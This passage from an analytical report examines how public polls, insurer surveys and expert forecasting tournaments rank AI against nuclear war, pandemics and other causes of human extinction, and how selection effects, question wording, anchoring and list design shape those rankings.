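Another insurer, Allianz (2026), found a similar jump when it asked 3,338 people to choose up to three main risks to business. AI ranked second, chosen by 32%. The next table compares the latest rankings with the previous year's.

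| Survey | What people ranked | AI in 2025 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Likeliest global crisis this year | Outside the top ten | 8th |
| World Economic Forum | Severity over two years | – | 30th |
| World Economic Forum | Severity over ten years | 6th | 5th |
| AXA, experts | Impact on society | 4th | 1st |
| AXA, public | Impact on society | 7th | 2nd |
| Allianz | Risk to business | 10th | 2nd |

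AI rose in every row that has a figure for both years. The AXA rows need some caution, because AXA changed both its panel and its list of risks in 2026. The previous edition, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), covered 25 risks, and a shorter list can change the order even if nobody changes their mind. The World Economic Forum's earlier rankings have a similar problem, because its question about the coming year let people choose up to five risks from a list of 20 until the 2025 edition, which switched to one choice from 33.

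AXA's rankings also follow the news. AI's first big rise among its experts, from 14th to fourth, came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Before 2026, climate change had lost first place only once, to pandemics in 2020. In 2026, during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, energy risks climbed back to fifth. Brice Teinturier of Ipsos, quoted in L'ADN, points out that a fall to second place doesn't mean climate change has stopped worrying people, because respondents have to choose between risks when they rank them.

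### Polls about the causes of extinction

Several polls have asked the public directly about human extinction. Most come from the polling company YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *British public perception of existential risks*, by Rethink Priorities researchers Elsey and Moss (2024), asked people to name causes of extinction without giving them a list. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of existential risk from AI, has asked a similar question four times.

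| Date | Country | Pollster | Sample | Question | Top cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | US | YouGov | 1,000 | How likely is each of nine causes to end humanity? | Nuclear weapons, 70% | 44%, seventh |
| April 2023 | US | YouGov | 1,000 | How concerned are you about each of the nine? | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each | 46%, fifth |
| April 2023 | US | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 | Which one cause is most likely? | Nuclear war, 42% | 4%, last of five named causes |
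| 2023 | Britain | YouGov, as reported by Elsey and Moss | – | Pick up to three causes from a list | Nuclear war, 55% | 17%, joint fifth |
| July–August 2024 | Britain | Elsey and Moss | 1,452 | Write down the three likeliest causes in the next 100 years | Climate change, 58% | 9%, seventh at best |
| December 2022 to latest round | US | Existential Risk Observatory | 300 | Write down three causes in the next 100 years, likeliest first | – | 7%, rising to 24% |

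The YouGov percentages in the first two rows include everyone who called a cause at least somewhat likely, or was at least somewhat concerned about it. AI isn't first in any of the polls with a published ranking.

In the 2024 British poll, six categories ranked ahead of AI: nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), asteroids and other cosmic events (25%), natural disasters (10%), climate change, and war in general. At least 33% of people must have mentioned war, since 75% mentioned either war or weapons of mass destruction.

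The categories also affect which risk ranks first. Climate change ranks above nuclear weapons by 58% to 42%, but combining all answers about war into one category and all answers about climate and the environment into another puts war first, by 75% to 65%. AI is far behind with either set of categories.

### Four ways to ask, four things to measure

Only the single-choice question shows how many people think AI is the most likely cause of extinction, which can't be worked out from the XPT's medians. In the American sample, 4% chose AI. But the question doesn't show how people rate the risks they didn't choose. Someone who chooses nuclear war may think AI is almost as dangerous, or may think AI extinction is science fiction.

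A poll that asks people to pick three causes from a list measures whether AI is among the three they think likeliest. It can produce a very different ranking from a single-choice poll, even if people's beliefs are the same in both. Suppose half the public thinks nuclear war is the likeliest cause, followed by AI and then a pandemic. The other half puts climate change first, followed by AI and then an asteroid. In a single-choice poll, nuclear war and climate change would get 50% each and AI would get nothing. If people picked three, AI would get 100% and the other four causes would get 50% each.

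Answers to open questions depend on what comes to mind. In Britain, 17% chose AI from YouGov's list, but only 9% wrote it down unprompted a year later. The later share was lower even though people had more chances to name AI, since most gave three causes and YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may think of it themselves but worry that it will look silly. In both cases, an open question would understate how many people take the danger seriously.

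The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to rank their three causes by probability, which could show how many put AI first. But its published figure counts everyone who mentions AI in any position. The Observatory treats this figure as a measure of awareness and accepts that someone may have heard about the risk from AI but consider other risks more likely.

A concern scale measures something vaguer. Rethink Priorities notes that people may read "how concerned are you?" as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. YouGov asked the same people about both likelihood and concern, and the rankings differed. An act of God ranked third by likelihood, at 62%, but sixth by concern, at 42%, perhaps because some believers don't see it as something to fear. AI ranked seventh by likelihood and fifth by concern.

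A concern scale also lets people say they are concerned about every threat. In the YouGov poll, 10% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. Concern about every threat can therefore rise at once, whereas in a single-choice question AI's share of the answers can rise only if another option's share falls.

These differences help explain how the public can give AI a high probability of causing extinction but rank it low among possible causes. In June 2023, two months after its single-choice poll, Rethink Priorities asked another 2,407 Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, three times the 5% that AI researchers gave that year. Yet in the earlier poll, only 4% of Americans had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, the smallest share for any of the five causes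 named.

If people meant both answers literally, most of those who gave AI 15% must have thought something else was at least as likely to wipe out humanity, which would make the total risk alarmingly high. It seems more likely that many of them didn't have a precise probability in mind. The most common answer for AI was about 1%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 26%. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not fully understand what their probabilities imply. The college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT had given AI only 2%. The public's estimates of AI risk are therefore very unstable, and AI's low rank is the more dependable of the two findings from 2023.

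### Whether AI has risen

The Existential Risk Observatory's series is the longest that asks about AI and extinction in the same way each time. The share of Americans who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. That round surveyed 300 people, so its figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 15% to 24% probably isn't. The Observatory calls its method rough because some participants don't take every question seriously and some contradict themselves. But these problems wouldn't create a rising trend if they were about the same in every round.

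Two American polls found a lot of worry in September 2026, after widely reported incidents with AI agents. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults interviewed between 24 and 27 September, reports that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In an earlier YouGov poll, from April 2023, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race, including 18% who were very concerned.

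An increase of 27 points is far too large to be sampling error. Some of it could come from the wording, since a threat to human survival sounds less final than the end of the human race. YouGov also let people call extinction by AI impossible before asking how concerned they were, but this probably made little difference. It had also got 46% a few days earlier, when it asked over 20,000 people about their concern without this step.

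The second poll began while several current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning in the press that AI could kill everyone. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. The two questions aren't equivalent, because a 5% chance that everybody dies could reasonably count as a significant risk, but few people would call it moderately likely.

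Measures of opinion have not all moved in the same direction. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development. In April 2023, 57% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The earlier proposal was milder, which may be why more people supported it.

So Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2023, but that doesn't mean they now rank it first. The reported results of the two September polls cover no cause of extinction other than AI. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI is higher than the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in 2023, but this doesn't show that AI has overtaken them, because concern about nuclear weapons may have risen as well. In Britain, the share of people who picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% in a YouGov poll taken just before Russia invaded Ukraine to 55% in 2023.

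AI's rise from seventh to second among AXA's public respondents is the best recent evidence on rank. It makes a similar rise in polls about extinction more plausible, but AXA's respondents were thinking about rights and jobs, and they answered in May and June. A new single-choice poll about extinction could cheaply settle whether AI has risen there too.

Concern could also rise as more people use AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But if younger people use AI more, age rather than AI use could explain much of this gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

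### How much weight the public's order deserves

One reason to take the public's views seriously is that most people haven't chosen a career because they fear AI. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll didn't know the subject in advance, since the invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", and Rethink Priorities adjusted the results to match the American population. No survey of AI safety researchers can limit selection effects to a similar degree.

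The public's order is also fairly stable. Nuclear war and climate change rank above AI in a single choice, a pick-three list and an open question, in two countries. Elsey and Moss call their order remarkably consistent with YouGov's. People answering at random wouldn't produce the same order twice. Fischhoff and MacGregor found that laypeople also rank ordinary causes of death fairly well.

Governments also have a good political reason to know how the public ranks the risks, because everyone would suffer in an existential catastrophe and governments can do little about one without public support. But this has no bearing on whether the public's ranking is correct.

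The main argument against relying on the public is that people's answers can agree because they all follow the same news. They have no experience of extinction to correct the impression that news gives them, and some of their answers reflect this. YouGov found that 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, but 66% were when it named nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are only one way for humanity to end, so anyone who worries about them ending it should worry at least as much about extinction in general. Naming a cause seems to give people something to picture, which probably raises concern about nuclear war more than concern about AI.

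Asteroids provide a further test of the public's ranking, because scientists can measure the risk they pose. In the 2024 British poll, 25% named asteroids or other cosmic events as a likely cause of extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% named AI. The XPT's superforecasters were sceptical about AI, but still thought it almost 90 times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural causes apart from disease. The public's order can be right only if the risk from AI is lower than almost any specialist or forecaster thinks. More likely, many respondents named asteroids because they were thinking of the extinction of the dinosaurs.

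The single-choice poll is easier to defend on this point because it set no deadline, and a large asteroid impact becomes quite likely over millions of years. Many people do think of extinction as remote. In 2022, only 15% of British adults told YouGov that they expected humanity to die out within 500 years, and 23% thought it never would. Someone thinking about the distant future could sensibly choose asteroids over AI, but their answer would then be of little use for judging the risks this century.

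The public's ranking is therefore weak evidence about which danger is more likely to end humanity, though it does show that most people do not put AI first. AI's recent rise in the ranking is weak evidence too. Anyone who dismisses its low rank in 2023 because most people had barely thought about AI should be equally cautious about a rise that followed months of alarming headlines.

People can rank a danger low and still want governments to act on it. In the 2022 British poll, only 16% picked the death of the world's bees as a likely cause of human extinction, but 72% wanted the government to have a plan for it. Support for planning against robots or AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in 2022, the largest increase for any threat. AXA's experts ranked AI fourth in 2023, but L'ADN reports that 64% of them thought it necessary to halt AI research.

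## How respondents come to be in the samples

Members of the public have little expertise, but selection affects their answers little. Selection is a larger problem among the specialists who put AI first, who chose a field, heard about a survey, agreed to answer it and, in the XPT, were asked to keep answering for four months. At each step, the people most worried about AI may have been the most likely to continue. The organisers also chose which risks to list and what to give people to read.

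Selection changes AI's rank only if the people it brings in order the risks differently from the people it leaves out. In a hypothetical population, half the people estimate a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance from nuclear war, while the other half estimate 0.1% and 0.02%. A survey that reached only the first half would produce estimates fifty times higher than the second half's, but both halves think extinction from AI is five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. If the second half instead estimated 0.2% for nuclear war, the same survey would miss everyone who ranks nuclear war first.

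### Choosing the subject

Most people who join AI safety already think AI is dangerous, and people closer to the subject tend to give higher estimates. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023, Ord gave 10%, and the people working on long-term AI risk who answered the 2021 poll gave 30%, though for a broader outcome. Someone who keeps a database of such estimates commented on that poll's write-up, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, that the poll's answers were notably higher than Ord's and those of the 2008 Oxford conference. Selection could explain this pattern, but so could people learning from studying the subject that the risk is high.

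The Harvard event gives a better idea of how strong self-selection can be, because its audience only had to turn up. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he wrote with the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, covers the 89 people who answered an anonymous survey both before and after the talk. Before the talk, their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. The survey question was based on one that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%.

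Self-selection probably doesn't explain all of that tenfold gap. In the Harvard version, respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, and only one of the seven bands they could choose was below 5%.

Another survey question is better evidence because it kept its original wording. Respondents said whether they agreed with the 2023 open letter that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but the gap of more than 50 points with the Harvard students is hard to explain without self-selection.

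People's first estimates did not differ significantly by how much they had read about the subject. Those who had heard only a little about AI risk arrived about as worried as self-described experts, so people may have come more because they were worried than because they knew the subject. The survey collected probabilities only for AI, so we can't tell whether this audience would also have given unusually high figures for nuclear war.

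### Recruiting through networks

Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the institute found its experts for the XPT by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and by asking its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked their expertise before the organisers chose 80. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. He accepts that the group had closer ties to effective altruism than people would expect of a group called experts, and that it may also have been younger than they would expect. He contrasts this with AI Impacts' method of starting from a defined list of published researchers, which at least lets readers know whom the answers are meant to represent.

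About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. The Musk Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund funded the tournament, and the last two have close ties to effective altruism.

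Going to a meetup is a crude marker of belief, since some people go once out of curiosity and others read the movement's forums every day without ever meeting anyone. A direct test would compare the forecasts of experts who had attended a meetup with those of experts who had not. Suppose, as a worst case, that 42% of the AI experts had attended a meetup too, and that all of them gave more than the group's median of 3%. Because at most 50% of the group can be above the median, only about one in seven of the other experts could also have given more than 3%. The median among those others could then be far below 3%.

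It is also unclear how much some of the AI experts knew about building AI. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the 169.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project relied even more on personal contacts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given very low estimates in the XPT. At the start, the median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% in the worried group and 0.1%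 among the sceptics. Choosing people for their answers is a sensible way to study a disagreement, but it means that neither median describes any wider group.

That project also found evidence that people in the same network don't form their views independently. Participants on both sides expected to revise their own estimates substantially if their peers revised theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information. This is reasonable, but it means that twenty experts recruited through one network provide less evidence than twenty who don't know each other. Karger and colleagues also found that the XPT participants who believed most strongly in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range estimates of it, as they might if most of the people they talked to shared their fears.

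### Replying and staying

AI Impacts' checks suggest that worried researchers weren't heavily overrepresented in its surveys, though they could still have been moderately overrepresented. The XPT's problem is more visible, since 51% of its experts dropped out, compared with 19% of its superforecasters.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT argues that the experts who joined and stayed were probably more open than most to unorthodox ideas, possibly including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter's reason is that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd thing for a working scientist to do. Selection of this kind could change the order of the risks as well as their estimated size, because people didn't need to be unusually open to fear nuclear war in 2022.

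The follow-up project gives this theory a little support. Some early reviewers of its report guessed that the worried participants were more open to experience than the sceptics. The sceptics seemed more conscientious, because they met more deadlines and put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried participants. But most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who were already in the habit of working this way, and the institute hadn't measured anyone's personality.

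Karger told Rodriguez that the dropouts made it much harder to measure how much the debate changed people's minds. He is less worried about the final estimates, because the people who stayed hardly changed theirs. But a median can shift when people leave, even if nobody changes an answer. If seven experts give 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the median is 1%. If the three with the lowest estimates drop out, it becomes 4%.

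Dropout can't have distorted the medians for AI extinction much. After 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, only about 72 can have remained, but their median is based on 88 people, so it must include forecasts from some who later left. The AI experts' median is based on 29 of the 32 people whom the organisers classed as AI specialists. Dropout could have distorted the pathogen estimates more, because they came from the closing survey, when only seven of the 14 biology experts were still answering. AI's lead over engineered pathogens is therefore less secure than its lead over nuclear war.

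There is little evidence on sceptics who refuse to give a number. Dietterich turned down AI Impacts' survey because he objected to its questions, and the organisers of the 2008 Oxford poll left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Refusals affect other risks as well. Only seven of the 31 researchers Denkenberger approached about nuclear war replied. Someone who refuses to put any probability on extinction could have ranked the risks in any order. But someone who answers the nuclear question and leaves AI blank because it sounds like science fiction would probably have put AI low, and each blank of that kind moves AI up the ranking.

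### The list and the reading material

The XPT's organisers recruited experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject. Karger says AI got 32 experts and climate change got nine because AI had more questions.

The tournament's list of extinction risks doesn't include climate change, but that probably isn't why AI came first. The British public names climate change more often than any other cause, and one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, who had assumed from the news that it would top the list, asked where it would rank. The superforecasters' total is larger than the sum of their medians for the listed causes, so it could include some risk from climate change. But Ord and MacAskill both consider direct extinction from climate change very unlikely, and there is no sign that the superforecasters disagreed.

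The organisers also gave participants background reading, which for AI included seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four of these were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay near one they have just seen, and the AI experts' 3% is not far from 5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about a thirteenth of that 5%, so if the list raised their estimates, they still stayed far below most of its figures. The list could still have affected how the risks ranked if the nuclear question came with much lower figures, such as Ord's 1 in 1,000.

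### Who makes the rankings

Critics often complain that communities focused on AI produce most of the rankings. The table lists the main rankings that compare AI with other causes of extinction or existential catastrophe.

| Ranking | Who produced it | Who answered | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | An Oxford institute for existential risk research | Conference participants | Tied for first |
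| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The Global Challenges Foundation, with Armstrong from the same institute | The authors | Anywhere from first to last |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord, a founder of effective altruism, at the same institute | Ord | First |
| Ragnarök series, 2022 values | Metaculus | Users of the site | First |
| XPT, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | First for extinction, second for catastrophe |
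| American poll, April 2023 | YouGov | The public | Seventh of nine |
| American poll, April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | The public | Last of five |
| British poll, 2023 | YouGov | The public | Joint fifth |
| British poll, 2024 | Elsey and Moss, of Rethink Priorities | The public | Seventh at best |

Taken literally, the complaint is wrong, because none of the nine comes from a group that works only on AI. AI Impacts is such a group, but its surveys contain no ranking. A looser version of the complaint is true, because six of the nine come from effective altruism or existential risk research, or took funding from them: the first three, the XPT and the two by Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to effective altruism. Metaculus would be a seventh if its users count, since Alexander suspects that the site is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk. Only YouGov's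 two polls have no obvious link to either field.

Those seven include all four rankings with AI first or tied for first, but also both of Rethink Priorities' polls, in which AI came near the bottom. The same movement gets opposite results depending on whether it surveys the public or people closer to the subject, so the choice of respondents seems to matter more than who runs the survey.

### Whether selection explains the order

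To erase AI's first place, selection would have to inflate the AI figure relative to the nuclear one by at least AI's lead. That lead is a factor of about five for the XPT's superforecasters, five and a half for the comparison between its AI and nuclear experts, and 100 for Ord.

Self-selection could plausibly have inflated the experts' estimate by a factor of five and a half. The Harvard audience's median was ten times the AI researchers', and even if the changed wording doubled the estimate, self-selection would have multiplied it by another five. The experts' ranking is therefore weak evidence by itself.

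The superforecasters differ because only about eight of the 89 had been to a meetup. Suppose those eight gave the highest answers on AI and the lowest on nuclear war. Leaving them out would move the AI median down four places in a sorted list of 88 and the nuclear median up four. That could close the fivefold gap between the medians, but only if the answers were distributed in an unusual way.

Sceptics of this evidence can reply that the superforecasters weren't outsiders either, since they had volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, read the organisers' background material, answered the same organisers' questions and spent months arguing with the experts. The debate is the least of these worries because it changed so few people's minds. The background reading is harder to dismiss, but the superforecasters didn't simply adopt the ranking that Ord had made familiar. They put nuclear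 war above engineered pathogens, and he did the reverse. Nor did the experts just repeat the movement's figures. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was surprised that the nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction is five and a half times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, which is the broader outcome.

In the summer of 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, more than three times the XPT superforecasters' 9%. But AI made up a smaller share of the Metaculus total. Alexander's 6% for an AI catastrophe is 20% of that total, against 24% for the superforecasters, and the Ragnarök figure from the same summer, 3.06%, would make the share smaller still. The shares are rough because the questions had different respondents, but they suggest that Metaculus attracts people who worry more about catastrophes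 in general, rather than about AI in particular.

Selection may well explain whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher as a risk of catastrophe. The experts, who have much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters do, put AI ahead of nuclear war, while the superforecasters reversed that order.

Recruitment may weaken the earlier evidence from the XPT's nuclear and biology experts, who thought extinction from AI more likely than extinction from the danger they study. They seem to have no reason to favour AI, but many of them may have joined through the same networks as the AI experts. A nuclear specialist who signs up for months of debate about human extinction may also be unlike most people who work on arms control.

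### Selection in the other direction

People may also join the field because the evidence persuaded them. Doctors who treat lung cancer are presumably more worried about smoking than most people, and nobody distrusts them for it. If the case for AI risk is good, those who have looked into it will be more worried than those who haven't, and discounting their estimates because they are worried would throw away the most informed opinions.

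The Harvard event is a small example of this process. Of the 35 people who changed their answer after the talk, 29 raised it, and the median rose to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. A skilled speaker can persuade newcomers whether or not he is right, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

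Specialists in other dangers also chose their subjects, yet many of them don't expect those dangers to end humanity. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could do it, but the comparison is imperfect because people take up volcanology for many reasons, while few people enter AI safety without fearing the technology. Nuclear specialists are a better comparison. In the XPT, they put the probability of nuclear extinction at about three times the figure given by experts in other subjects. If selection explained that whole gap, and AI experts overrated AI risk by the same factor, the corrected figures would be 1% for AI and about 0.18% for nuclear war, so AI would still rank higher.

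Some kinds of selection lower AI's ranking. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everybody is unlikely to spend a career building it, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* accepts that this self-selection could make AI researchers' estimates too low. Superforecasters are used to short-range questions, where predicting little change is usually right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics in its follow-up project, most of them superforecasters, relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption would lower estimates of the risk from an unprecedented danger like AI more than from nuclear war, which the world has feared for decades.

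The commenter with the theory about openness also proposed a test that would recruit university staff and doctoral students who don't work on existential risk and put them through the same months of reading and argument. Their ranking would come from people who had studied the question without first choosing it as their subject. The commenter expects that some self-selection would remain, because anyone who agreed to spend that long discussing existential risk with strangers would already be unusually open to the idea.

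## Experiments on how the question is asked

Changing how a question is asked can move an estimate more than changing who answers it. In the XPT's survey of American college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. (The institute's report gives the number of graduates as 912, while other accounts give about 480, perhaps because not everyone answered every question.) The institute then asked the same people again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to give the chance of each outcome by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

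In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives the new medians as 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are cited as the experiment's result, but they answer different questions. The first is 750,000 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 2%.

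The new figures are no more believable than the old ones. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million per century, and astronomers can measure that risk better than any other on his list. The graduates' figure for all causes together is a fifteenth of Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone.

The experiment can't test whether AI comes first, because the institute quotes no median in the new format for nuclear war, pathogens or any named danger other than AI. AI's median was 40% of the total when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, so its share changed little even though both estimates fell sharply. If percentages had inflated the AI estimate more than the others, AI's share should have fallen with the switch to odds. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the two medians may come from different people and all four figures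 are suspiciously round.

### The scale and the examples

The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It had also asked these people before, and some may have taken the second round as a sign that their first answers were wrong.

A further survey suggests that the examples affected people's estimates. Karger says that after the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have had no idea how likely extinction is, or they may have meant "very unlikely" and chosen the number closest to that. Either way, their estimates depended on which number was lowest on the list.

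Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A percentage scale may also act as an anchor, since most people are used to whole numbers between 1 and 99. Karger mentions a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%.

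Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT disagreed about whether the odds format or the examples lowered the answers. One argued that people mostly see odds used for very rare things, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things that could easily happen, such as a party winning an election, so odds would lower the answers even with very few examples. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test. One group would see the lightning and presidency examples as percentages (0.0003% and 0.00001%), while another would answer in odds after seeing only everyday examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

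Research on how people read probabilities gives the first reader some support. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". Someone would then need a smaller probability to express the same worry in odds. But these experiments tested how people read numbers, not how they produce them, and the evidence on formats is mixed. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review that covers weather forecasts, describes earlier studies that favoured frequencies and a 2009 study in which people understood probabilities better. It also describes a series of experiments in which the format mattered much less than whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make. Nothing in this research suggests that a change of scale alone could shrink an estimate by a factor of 600,000, so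 the examples probably account for most of the drop.

One drawback of the 1-in-X format for ranking risks is that each risk has its own denominator, and a bigger number means a smaller danger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing risks that have different denominators. Asking how many times in 10 million each disaster would happen would avoid this problem, but people may find that hard to picture. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that asked Dutch cancer specialists to imagine a hundred patients with a rare cancer and certain other characteristics. Even the specialists found this demanding, if not impossible, and imagining 10 million versions of the next century would presumably be harder.

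Examples can also improve estimates. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger points out that the example helped in this one case and that nobody yet knows whether examples help on average.

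There are also records of deaths from stings. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nothing comparable exists for AI, and that we can't use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The lightning comparison is meant to help people put a number on a belief they already have, not to provide that kind of evidence. But if the argument is right, people have less evidence to draw on for AI than for nuclear war, which has a history of crises, known arsenals and two bombed cities. The format of the question could then move the AI estimate more than the nuclear one, which would be enough to change the ranking.

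### Different beliefs, same answer

The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were roughly 0.4% from AI and 0.07% from nuclear war. The next table shows how one person with those beliefs might report them.

| How the person answers | AI | Nuclear war | AI divided by nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the exact beliefs | 0.4% | 0.07% | 5.7 |
| Never answers below 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
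| Misreads one remembered case in a hundred | 1.39% | 1.07% | 1.3 |
| Gives odds to the nearest power of ten | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The second row no longer shows the order of the two dangers, although the person has a definite opinion about it. Rounding odds to a power of ten exaggerates AI's lead in this example, but it still gives the two dangers different values.

The third row uses a theory from *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), which explains many biases in judgement as effects of random noise. In this theory, people estimate how common something is by recalling cases, and sometimes count a case that doesn't belong or miss one that does. If they get a share *d* of the cases wrong, their average estimate for an event with probability *p* is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. When *p* is tiny, nearly all of the estimate is *d*. The paper tested the theory on ordinary Irish weather, which people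 can remember. Nobody remembers an extinction, so the formula shows how noise could affect estimates of small probabilities but doesn't measure its effect in the XPT.

The floor in the second row probably explains why the graduates put both AI and nuclear war at 2%, since they later gave estimates far below 1% when they had an easy way to do so.

For people who are more worried about AI, a floor on answers hides part of AI's lead. Someone who believes the risk is 3% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war thinks the AI risk is 30 times as high, but with a floor of 1%, they would report it as only three times as high.

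Rounding is a problem above 1% as well. *Public opinion about existential risk* surveyed 395 Americans, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years were 1%, 5% and 20%. When many people give the same few numbers, a median can also look more certain than it is. One reader of the XPT announcement noticed that the confidence intervals for total extinction risk were narrow, with the superforecasters' upper bound only twice the lower. Another replied that forecasters round their answers. If a large block of people all say 1%, the median will be 1% in almost any sample from the group, even if the rest disagree widely.

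### How a list moves probability

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the probabilities people give depend on how a questionnaire divides up the possibilities, a bias they called partition dependence. When people spread probability over a list, they seem to start by giving every entry an equal share and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis still showed it.

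In an invented example, someone is sure that a catastrophe will happen and has to say how likely each possible cause is. Their answers fall halfway between their real beliefs and an equal probability for every cause.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Answers when the list has three entries | 41.7% | 34.2% | 24.2% |
| Answers when nuclear war has two entries, deliberate and accidental | 37.5% | 42.5% | 20% |

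With three entries, the bias toward equal shares brings the estimates closer together, but AI stays first. With four entries, two of them for nuclear war, the equal share is 25%. The bias pulls each nuclear entry toward that share, so together they add up to more than AI. Under this bias, splitting a danger into parts raises its total estimate, even though each part looks small.

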